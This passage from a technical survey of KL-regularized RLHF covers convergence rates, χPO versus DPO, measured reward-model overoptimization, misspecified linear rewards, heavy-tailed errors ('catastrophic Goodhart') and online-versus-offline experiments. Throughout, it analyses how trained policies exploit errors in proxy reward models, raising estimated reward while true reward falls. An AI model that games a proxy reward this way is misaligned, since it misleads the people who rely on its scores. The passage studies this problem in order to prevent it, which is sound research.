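| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.200 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

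When β is fixed, the regularized gap shrinks at the fast rate, but the true-reward bound levels off at 0.2. Tuning β lets the true-reward bound keep falling, but only by a factor of ten for each hundredfold increase in data.

The two rates are compatible because they describe different tasks. The fast rate applies to learning one policy π* that stays fixed as n grows. As β falls, π* moves further from the reference model and becomes harder to learn. At the best β, the bound on the regularized gap equals βK, which exceeds β when K is above 1, so the problem is already on the slow side of the crossover described earlier. No choice of β could restore the fast rate, because the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues for true reward is of order √(d/n). Zhao and colleagues give the intuition that estimating the rewards alone takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

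For unrelated rewards, Ji and colleagues' small-β bound for the pessimistic KL-PCB, √(S·A·C*/n), has no factor of 1/β. The true-reward bound adds βK, which vanishes as β shrinks. C* must then measure coverage of the optimal policy at that small β. In this regime, pessimism and coverage control the error, and the KL penalty contributes almost nothing.

Bounds with a factor of e^(2/β), such as those for greedy sampling, allow much less freedom in choosing β. Keeping that factor below n requires β to be above 2/log n, which keeps βK above 2K/log n. This limit is 0.14K for a million comparisons and about 0.10K for a billion. Reducing βK to ε requires β = ε/K, which makes the factor e^(2K/ε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is 485 million for K = 1 and about 5 × 10^34 for K = 4.

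The problem is worse when an episode contains several decisions. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, studied a method that updates its estimate of each action's long-run value one observation at a time. Without pessimism, their sample size for H decisions contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10^13 for five decisions even at β = 1. Their pessimistic version has the same 1/ε rate without this factor. Pessimism may therefore be optional if β stays fixed at a large value, but it is much harder to do without if β has to fall.

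### Why a KL penalty does not prevent overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the estimated reward but lowers the true one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it when the data cover only some policies well. Their target is the true-reward gap against any comparison policy π, and they measure coverage by

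C_π = E_π [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)].

C_π is the average, under π, of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π0. It equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence defined earlier. If e is the root-mean-square reward error on the reference model's responses, after subtracting a suitable function of the prompt, then Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the average error under π by e · √C_π.

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives with probability one in a million, C_π is a million and the KL divergence is 13.8. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.69, so a reward overestimate of 1 outweighs it. The χ² penalty at the same β is about 25,000.

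Huang and colleagues give an example of this with one prompt and n comparisons of the reference model's responses. Only two reward functions are possible, and the learner picks the wrong one.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

With probability at least 6% (about 13% for large n), neither a1 nor a2 appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. It can't be expected to find a1 in this case, but it should at least match the policy that always gives a0, since a0 makes up half the dataset and C_π for that policy is only 2.

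The KL-regularized policy gives a2 more often than a0 when β is below 1/(2 log n). The next table shows this policy's true-reward gap against always giving a0, for a million comparisons. It also shows the gap for χPO, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, when it uses the same wrong estimate.

| β | KL penalty (DPO) | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |
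| 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

DPO does well here at β = 0.1, so this example alone does not rule out a good choice of β. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally frequent prompt on which a0 is better than everything else by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.025 for a million comparisons. A policy with a large β gives a0 too rarely on this prompt. For every β, the loss is either at least 1/16 or at least log 2/(16 log n). The second bound is only about 0.003 at a million comparisons, but halving it requires squaring n. Because the second prompt's reward depends on n, the example shows that learning is very slow at large β, but not that the loss persists on one fixed problem.

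The same result covers a variant of DPO that adds a supervised term to raise the probability of the reference model's responses. Other researchers had proposed this term as a form of pessimism and proved guarantees for convex classes of rewards. Those guarantees still hold for linear rewards, because the usual linear class is convex, unlike a class with just two reward functions. The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues also controls true reward in the linear case under single-policy coverage. The counterexample therefore shows that a KL penalty cannot replace pessimism, but it does not rule out every method that uses one.

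### How χPO changes the objective

χPO penalizes the sum of the χ²-divergence and the KL divergence, both multiplied by β. In practice this changes one line of DPO. Write u for π(a|x)/π0(a|x). Where DPO uses β log u as the implied reward, χPO uses

β · (u + log u),

and it clips the difference between the two responses' implied rewards to a fixed range. The term u comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm has a technical role. A pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines the reward that produced it. Any positive weight on the KL part prevents this and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

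The new penalty limits how much overestimating a response's reward can raise its probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under χPO's objective makes no response more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as π0 does. At β = 0.1 the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty.

Combining two earlier steps shows why this controls true reward. For a policy trained with an explicit reward and the χ² penalty, the χ²-regularized gap is at most e²/(2β), by the argument for strongly convex penalties. The conversion inequality works for any penalty, and here it gives

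V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ e²/(2β) + β(C_π − 1)/2.

With the best β, the right side is e · √(C_π − 1). Since e shrinks as 1/√n, the bound shrinks at the same slow rate, and the only coverage it depends on is that of π. A KL penalty would make the second term smaller, because KL(π ‖ π0) is at most log C_π, but the first term would then depend on the coverage of the learned policy or on a factor exponential in 1/β.

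Huang and colleagues proved the corresponding guarantee for χPO, where the policy replaces the explicit reward. If the policy class comes from rewards between 0 and R, the true-reward gap against π is at most of order

R · e^(2R) · √(C_π · log(N/δ)/n)

for the best β, where N is the number of candidate rewards. The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry curve again, and contains R but not 1/β. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works without that knowledge, at the price of C_π in place of √C_π.

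The guarantee assumes that a reward exists. For general preferences, which may be cyclic, data that covers the best policy is provably not enough. In one counterexample, every algorithm's worst-case loss in the unregularized game is at least 1/8, however large the dataset.

Comparing the sample requirements of χPO and the fast-rate results is misleading unless one also looks at what each result bounds. On sample requirements alone, χPO appears to need more.

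| Method | Quantity bounded | What the data must cover | Samples for ε, apart from class size and reward range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | KL-regularized gap, β fixed | every response | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| KL-PCB | KL-regularized gap, β fixed | π* for that β | D²(π*)/(βε) |
| Greedy sampling | KL-regularized gap, β fixed | the reference model's responses | e^(2/β)/(βε) |
| χ² penalty, explicit reward | χ²-regularized gap, β fixed | the reference model's responses | 1/(βε) |
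| χPO | true-reward gap against π, β tuned | π | C_π/ε² |

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. At β = 0.005 and one pass, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. The same β constrains χPO's policy more strongly than DPO's, so the two methods were not compared at equal distance from π0. The results show that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β or too much training, but they do not show that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

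### Measured overoptimization

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. With D = √KL(π̂ ‖ π0), the gold reward followed

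D · (a − b·D) for best-of-k sampling, and D · (a − b·log D) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at D = a/(2b) and the second at D = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-k formula to data with k up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

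The observed fall in gold reward requires something other than independent normal noise in the proxy, such as heavier-tailed errors or errors that depend on the response. If the gold reward is normal and the proxy equals it plus independent normal noise, gold reward rises on average by a fixed fraction of any gain in proxy reward. It would therefore grow more slowly than proxy reward but never fall.

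Most of these runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, setting β is only one of several ways to choose a stopping point, as far as true reward is concerned.

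Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and measured how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, n. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied n from 600 to 300,000 and tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak grew roughly as √(log n), both for best-of-k sampling and for an approximate Gibbs policy. This formula explained 97–99% of the variance with noiseless labels and about 95–96% with Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels. A √n formula fitted far worse. Over this range √(log n) is nearly a linear function of log n, and the data for the smallest proxy do not distinguish between the two.

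Their theory explains the slow growth with a model in which every response has its own independent, normally distributed reward. If σ is the standard deviation of those rewards and every compared response is a possible answer to the prompt, a policy within divergence K of π0 can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2n)}).

The KL budget should then grow only as log n. For normal rewards, a Gibbs policy for the true reward has divergence σ²/(2β²), so the matching β is about σ/√(2 log n). Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million lowers this β from 0.20σ to 0.17σ, whereas the earlier rule β ∝ 1/√n lowers it by a factor of ten. The rules differ because each comparison improves the estimate for every response that shares the features when rewards are linear, but provides no information about responses outside the dataset when rewards are independent. The experiments tested new prompts, so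 the proxies must have generalized to some extent, yet their gains grew as slowly as the independent model predicts.

A safe KL budget also varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF (2025)* trained three sizes of the Pythia language model with an entropy bonus instead of a penalty for diverging from π0. At similar divergences from π0, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse.

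### Which gap should a theorem bound?

Supporters of the regularized gap can point out that it uses the objective that engineers actually optimize. A fitted reward reflects only what labellers noticed in the pairs they saw, while the reference model also has fluency, knowledge and habits that nobody scored. On this view, the penalty represents a real preference for keeping them. In a Bayesian reading, which Liu traces to Korbak and colleagues (2022), the reference model acts as the prior, the reward as evidence and π* as the posterior. The regularized gap here measures how closely the learned policy matches the posterior. Someone who wants to sample varied answers from the posterior has no reason to prefer the single highest-reward response.

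The case for measuring the gap in true reward depends on how people choose β. If engineers try several values and keep the one whose responses people like best, the KL penalty is a tool for coping with a faulty reward estimate. A theorem about the regularized gap instead treats staying close to the reference model as part of the goal. The effect can be large. In the earlier example with β = 10, the reference model was within 0.0125 of the regularized optimum before any training.

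Much of this dispute depends on whether β is fixed before anyone sees the data. If moving away from π0 is undesirable in itself and β represents how undesirable it is, the 1/ε sample sizes are the relevant ones. If β is instead tuned for true reward, the relevant sample size is of order 1/ε², and the fast rate is one of the results used to derive it.

One experimental result fits neither account well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* examines reference resets, which periodically replace π0 with the current policy during training. If each stage reaches its optimum, k stages with coefficient β produce a policy proportional to π0 · exp(k·r̂/β), the same policy as a single stage with coefficient β/k. In the experiments, the two procedures reached similar scores on the reward model, but resets achieved significantly higher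 true reward. The Gibbs formula cannot explain this difference, which the paper attributes to training dynamics.

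## What happens when the true reward is not linear in the features?

The rates so far assume that some choice of weights reproduces the true reward exactly. This may not hold for frozen features from a language model's last layer. For example, people may like longer answers only up to a point, but a linear function of a single length feature cannot level off.

Let r̄ be the linear reward that maximum likelihood would reach with unlimited comparisons of the kind collected. The reward error then has two parts:

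Δ = (r̂ − r̄) + (r̄ − r*).

The first part is the estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the approximation error, which does not.

The variance formula for the regularized gap holds for any reward error, so it applies to the sum. The variance of a sum is at most twice the sum of the variances, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · max_t E_x [ Var_{p_t}(r̂ − r̄) + Var_{p_t}(r̄ − r*) ].

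With unlimited data and adequate coverage, the first variance vanishes and the gap approaches

(1/β) ∫₀¹ t · E_x Var_{p_t}(r̄ − r*) dt,

where the policies p_t now run from π* to the Gibbs policy for r̄. This limit is the approximation-error floor. If the approximation error is small compared with β, the floor is about 1/(2β) times its variance under π*.

Close to the floor, the gap also stops scaling with the square of the estimation error. Squaring the sum of the two errors produces a cross term, so the gap rises or falls in proportion to the estimation error itself.

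### The fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared

If the true reward is linear, comparisons of any informative pair lead to the same weights given enough labels, but if it isn't, different pairs lead to different weights. Suppose one prompt has three responses whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2, and whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability, and β = 0.5. A linear reward has only a slope to fit. The table shows the results with unlimited labels.

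| Pairs compared | Fitted slope | Probabilities of the three responses | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.175 |
| Second and third | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.163 |
| Both pairs equally often | 0.47 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 | 0.049 |
| (Best possible slope) | 0.38 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.59 | 0.044 |

For comparison, π* gives the three responses probabilities of 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47.

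The first pair has a true reward difference of 1, so the fit extends that slope to the third response and overestimates its reward. The last pair has no reward difference, so the fit gives the feature zero weight and the policy stays at the reference model. In the even mix, the higher-feature response wins 73% of the votes in one pair and 50% in the other. The model must predict the same win rate for both pairs, and a slope of 0.47 gives the average, about 62%.

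Training on the first pair alone gives a slightly larger regularized gap than no training, even with unlimited labels drawn from the correct distribution. No slope brings the gap below 0.044. At β = 0.1, the best slope still leaves a gap of 0.041, so the smallest achievable gap no longer grows in proportion to 1/β once the approximation errors are larger than β.

### What new comparisons can and cannot repair

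Now suppose the learner starts with the slope of 1 and, in each round, discards its old data, collects plenty of new comparisons with both responses drawn from its current policy, and refits. At first, the policy gives the third response 87% of the time and the second 12%, so most pairs of different responses compare these two, and the votes split evenly between them. The slope falls to 0.17, rises to 0.43 in the next round, and settles near 0.36. The gap drops from 0.175 to 0.076 and then to about 0.045.

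On-policy data work here because they move the comparisons to the responses that the policy gives. The learner ends up very close to the best slope, but its reward estimate is still linear in the feature. The remaining gap of 0.044 would disappear only with another feature, such as one that separates the first response from the other two.

Old data can do harm when the reward is not linear in the features. If the learner keeps its original comparisons of the first pair and adds an equal number from its current policy, the slope settles at 0.72 and the gap at 0.10. In a realizable problem, the same weights would fit both the old and new comparisons, and discarding the old ones would only waste labels.

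### How large the constant error can be

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give a bound for RLHF with a fixed dataset and an explicit reward model. They assume that some linear reward lies within ε_app of r* at every prompt and response. Their target is the true-reward gap against the best policy, and with high probability they bound it by a term of order

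Λ · √(d/n) + 2ε_app,

up to logarithms, plus the difference between the true-reward gap and the regularized gap. Here Λ is the largest coverage factor in any feature direction. The difference between the two gaps is at most β times the difference in KL divergence, as in the previous section. The term 2ε_app has no n in it, so more comparisons do not reduce it.

The factor of 2 in the slow argument arises because, if the estimate is within ε_app of the truth everywhere, the comparison-policy error and the learned-policy error are each at most ε_app. Curvature gives a better bound on the regularized gap. The reward error has a range of at most 2ε_app, so the earlier bound w²/(8β) becomes ε_app²/(2β). At β = 0.1 and ε_app = 0.02, this is 0.002, compared with 0.04 from the slow argument.

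Both figures assume that training finds a reward about as accurate as the best linear one. Nika and colleagues derive their bound from a theorem in which a linear reward generates the labels. When a nonlinear reward generates them, maximum likelihood may produce a much less accurate estimate, and the loss can exceed 2ε_app. Suppose three responses have features 0, 0.1 and 1 and true rewards 0.48, 0.49 and 0.20. The line 0.5 − 0.3φ is within 0.02 of all three. If people compare only the first two, the fitted slope is +0.1, because the second response is better by 0.01 over a distance of 0.1. The estimate therefore ranks the third response highest, although it is by far the worst. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the policy gives that response 56% of the time, and the regularized gap is 0.13. The data cover the only feature direction, but the two compared responses are so close together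 that a small departure from linearity reverses the slope.

### Online learning with a known approximation error

In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that collects its own data and receives noisy ratings between rounds. They argue that existing conditions for misspecified bandits do not carry over directly, for two reasons. First, those conditions come from analyses that compare the learner with a policy that always picks the best response, whereas the regularized benchmark is the Gibbs policy for the true reward. Second, when there are several successive decisions, the KL penalty changes the quantities the learner must predict.

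With a single decision, the approximation error ζ is the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward in the class. The benchmark is still π*, whose definition does not require r* to belong to the class.

The second reason matters more when an episode has H decisions. The value of an action then includes the value of the situation it leads to. Without a penalty, that value is the maximum of the estimates f(a) over the next actions. With the penalty, it is

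β · log E_π0 e^(f(a)/β),

which depends on both β and the reference model. A class that represents the first kind of value well may represent the second badly. Hong and colleagues therefore require the class to come within ζ of the regularized value at every step, but only for the estimates that the algorithm itself produces, not for every conceivable estimate.

The bandit algorithm MR-KL-UCB adds the constant ζ to the bonus in optimistic KL-UCB and clips the raised estimate to the range from 0 to 1.

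The extra ζ ensures that the raised estimate is never below the true reward. The proof requires this to average the squared error under the learner's policy. Adding ζ has little effect on that policy, since a constant shift changes the Gibbs policy only where the estimate is clipped.

With high probability, the stated regret over T rounds is of order

(1/β) · [ d_E · log(NT/δ) + T · ζ² ],

where d_E is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate rewards. (The paper writes η for 1/β and uses β for the size of the bonus.) When ζ = 0, this is the logarithmic bound for KL-UCB. Otherwise the average gap per round levels off at order ζ²/β, in agreement with the floor derived above. The bound for H decisions has the same structure, with H² · d_E/β for learning, up to logarithms, and H³ · T · ζ²/β for misspecification.

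The misspecification term in the bandit theorem looks too small. The proof allows the fitted reward to differ from the best one in the class by a total squared error λ on past data, and λ has to be at least of order Tζ². It then bounds the sum of squared uncertainties by the eluder dimension alone, but that sum also grows with λ. With one weight between 0 and 1, a feature that always equals 1, and λ = 100, the sum reaches about 560 after 10,000 rounds, while the eluder dimension is about 5. A larger bonus repairs the argument, at the cost of a regret of order

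(d_E/β) · [ log(NT/δ) + T · ζ² ].

The guarantee then has a floor of d_E · ζ²/β. For linear rewards, d_E is about d, so with thousands of features the guarantee is useful only if ζ is tiny.

The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies with different guesses for ζ and using a model-selection procedure to choose among them. They leave pairwise comparisons and heavy-tailed reward errors to future work.

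### Reward errors with heavy tails

A uniform bound on the approximation error rules out enormous errors on a few responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without such a bound. It writes the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error, and considers the distribution of the error over responses from the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

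If the estimated reward is heavy-tailed, some policies provably have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. For any constant c, a policy can raise the probability of the responses whose estimated reward exceeds some large t to about c/t. This adds at least about c to the average estimate, while the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

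Suppose a response's estimated reward exceeds x with probability x^−3 under the reference policy, for x above 1. Responses with estimates above 1,000 appear once in a billion attempts. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 attempts raises the average estimated reward by 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.013. If the estimated reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same divergence would allow an increase of at most 0.16. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged, so almost none of the apparent improvement is real. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

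In this case Z(x), the normalizing sum in the Gibbs formula, is infinite for every β, so no Gibbs policy exists and none of the bounds in the earlier sections applies. Bounded rewards cannot produce this failure, and linear rewards with bounded weights and features are bounded because their range is at most B. But clipping a reward to make it bounded has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses.

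To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined two, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out worse cases.

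Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises true reward without limit when error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound. Light tails are not enough without independence, which is doubtful in practice. For example, an estimate could be noisy for mediocre responses, with true reward between −1 and 1, and exact for all others. Even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward, the highest estimates come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization measured by Gao, Schulman and Hilton to some dependence of this kind.

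### A guarantee from correlation

The χ² penalty, which also underlies χPO, gives a guarantee that needs neither independence nor light tails. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the estimated and true rewards have finite variances and a positive correlation ρ on the reference model's responses. Let V(π) be the expected true reward as before, Ṽ(π) the expected estimated reward, and σ and σ̃ the two standard deviations under π0. For any policy π that uses only responses π0 can produce,

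(V(π) − V(π0))/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (Ṽ(π) − Ṽ(π0))/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) · (C_π − 1)) ].

Here C_π is the average probability ratio from the previous section, and C_π − 1 is the χ²-divergence without the factor of 1/2 used earlier.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π0. The estimated reward minus ρ times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under π0. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its mean under π is at most √((1 − ρ²) · (C_π − 1)). Rearranging gives the result.

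In the three-response example, every linear estimate with a positive slope has a correlation of 0.87 with the true reward. For the policy with slope 1, the inequality guarantees an improvement in true reward of at least 0.26 over the reference model, and the actual improvement is 0.32. However, this policy has a worse regularized gap than the reference model because it is penalized for concentrating on the third response, while π* divides its probability between two responses.

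In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.013 has a χ²-divergence of about 1,000. This makes the right side of the inequality far below zero unless the correlation is nearly perfect, so the inequality does not guarantee that the policy's apparent gain is real.

Maximizing the right side amounts to maximizing the estimated reward minus a penalty of σ̃ · √(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the divergence. This penalty grows stronger as the correlation ρ weakens. The theoretical penalty requires knowing ρ, which takes some measurements of true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths in their experiments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same framework.

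The guarantee is relative to the reference model and does not bound the distance to the best policy. It may also fail to guarantee any improvement when improvement is possible. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, but the right side of the bound is never positive for any policy. Their language-model test used a larger reward model as the true reward. With the best penalty strength for each method, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 without any penalty. The runs with KL varied by about 0.27, so the test shows a clear benefit from regularizing but only a slight one from replacing KL with χ².

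### Using imperfect rewards to choose comparisons

A wrong reward can still help decide which responses to show to labellers. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner with W existing reward models of unknown quality. (This is not the Huang group that proposed χPO.) In the paper's summarization experiments, these reward models include two automatic measures of overlap with expert summaries and two larger language models.

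Their starting point is that a policy with a small regularized gap also covers π* well. For rewards between 0 and R,

E_π* [π*(a|x)/π(a|x)] ≤ 1 + κ · (J(π*) − J(π))/β, where κ is of order e^(2R/β).

This fails without a KL penalty, because a policy can always give a nearly optimal response and never the best one. In the three-response example, the left side is 2.4 for the policy with slope 1, 1.3 for the reference model and 1.2 for the policy from the even mix, which ranks them in the same order as their gaps. The general bound is much looser because of the constant κ. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, so the inequality gives little information unless the gap is tiny.

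Transfer policy optimization (TPO) uses some of its labels to run an ordinary online method such as XPO. It uses the rest to compare responses from the reference model with responses from whichever candidate policy has the highest estimated regularized value. The candidates are the Gibbs policies of the W source rewards and a policy trained offline on all the human labels collected so far. TPO estimates the values of the source policies optimistically, so that it tries each of them, and the value of the offline policy pessimistically, so that it relies on that policy only once the evidence is good.

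Let Δ_min be the regularized gap of the best source policy. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range, the regret is of order W√T while T is below W²/Δ_min², and of order √T once T is sufficiently far above that threshold. With four sources (W = 4) and a best gap of 0.05, the threshold is about 6,400 rounds. Neither expression contains the eluder dimension or a similar measure of the reward class, although the √T rate can take many rounds to apply when β is small. Both grow much faster in T than the logarithmic regret of KL-UCB.

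The final policy comes from human labels, and the source rewards only influence which responses people compare, so errors in the source rewards do not impose a minimum suboptimality. But Huang, Li and colleagues assume that the policy class contains π*. If the learner's own features cannot represent the true reward, better comparisons can at most move the fit to the best slope, as in the three-response example.

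## Do experiments with language models bear out the predictions?

The bounds lead to four predictions that experiments with language models could check:

1. With the same number of labels, comparing responses from an updated policy works better than comparing responses from the reference model alone.
2. The advantage is larger when the best policy is further from the reference model, which then covers it less well.
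3. A few rounds of updating bring most of the benefit.
4. For a fixed β, the regularized gap eventually shrinks as 1/n.

Most experiments agree with the first prediction, and some give indirect support to the second and third. None of them tests the fourth.

Experimenters use the word "online" for two procedures. In the one the theorems cover, the learner receives new labels that depend on the true reward. In the other, used in many experiments, the learner writes new responses, but a reward model fitted to the original labels ranks them. This second procedure often improves results, even though it adds no information about people's preferences and theorems about new labels therefore give no reason to expect an improvement.

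### Equal numbers of labels

Xiong and colleagues included an early test of the first prediction in the paper that presented their theorems. They used UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward in place of human labellers. The policy was Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a 3-billion-parameter model. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, and β was 0.1. The offline methods learned from 77,000 labelled pairs. The hybrid version of GSHF started with 25,000 of those pairs and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, with the reference model as the enhancer.

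The table gives the average gold reward on held-out prompts and on 5,000 prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The last column counts wins plus half the ties against offline DPO on 100 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | New gold labels | Gold reward | Gold reward on UltraFeedback | Score against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
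| Offline DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% |
| Multi-step RSO | none | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57% |
| Hybrid GSHF | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65% |

Hybrid GSHF beat offline DPO by 0.52, even though Xiong and colleagues used the gold reward to pick the best DPO checkpoint. They also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the reference model. Two policies with equal divergence have the same KL penalty, so the one with more gold reward has the higher regularized objective for any β. Each round of hybrid GSHF produced a higher curve than the round before.

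But most of the improvement did not require new labels. Multi-step RSO (rejection sampling optimization) fits a reward to the offline labels, samples responses from approximately its Gibbs policy, ranks them with the same reward, and runs DPO on the ranked responses. It achieved 0.44 of the 0.52 improvement on held-out prompts and 0.70 of the 0.75 on UltraFeedback. The multiple steps make the sampling feasible. If the best response's reward is 1 above the average and β is 0.1, direct rejection sampling from the reference model accepts only about one response in 22,000. Sampling from a series of Gibbs policies with gradually smaller β raises the acceptance rate at each step to more than a third.

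Longer responses may explain part of the increase in gold reward. The hybrid policy's responses grew by 63% over the three rounds and ended 9% longer than those of offline DPO.

Xiong and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-SFT, using the best of eight sampled responses for exploration. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Preview on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. The win rate rose in each of three rounds and passed that of an offline DPO model in the second. It ended at 30.5%, or 24.2% after correcting for length. This comparison is less controlled than the first, because another project had trained the offline model on UltraFeedback's existing comparisons.

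These early experiments used models that are now far behind the best available. They remain useful mainly because they matched the label budget, which later studies with stronger models often did not do.

### More rounds and fresher responses

Kim and colleagues tested repeated DPO, the method in their theorem about improving coverage. On a Reddit summarization task, they used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller, and β = 0.1. The online policy improved a lot over five rounds, while offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data, stopped improving early and then got worse. However, the online policy received new labels in every round, so it ended with five times as many labels as offline DPO.

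On general chat, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.05, the starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds, while offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over its data. Over half of the online improvement came in the first round, when all the responses came from the starting model. The shrinking gains are consistent with the third prediction, although the win rate was still rising when the experiment stopped. Offline DPO scored higher on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

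To test how often the sampling policy (the model that generates responses) needs updating, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of training steps between updates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks: mathematics, where a program checked the final answers, and ordinary user requests from the WildChat dataset, where the reward model Athene-RM-8B ranked the responses.

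| Steps between updates of the generator | Accuracy on Math500 | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never updated (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | – |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | – | 78.7% |
| 1 (online DPO) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Slightly outdated responses worked almost as well as fresh ones, and both worked much better than responses from the starting model. The coverage theory predicts this pattern, since a recent version of the policy still covers the current one well. The pattern also fits the second prediction, because data became much less useful only when the generator remained the starting model throughout. But training on user requests lasted 1,500 steps, so even updating the generator every ten steps means about 150 updates. The result shows that the generator can lag behind the policy, but it doesn't show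 that three or four rounds are enough.

Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model along with the generator in some runs. Like the reference resets discussed earlier, this weakens the effective penalty, so part of the improvement may come from a changed objective.

Success on the training reward did not always carry over to other tasks. Online training on user requests reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

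### New responses with the same labels

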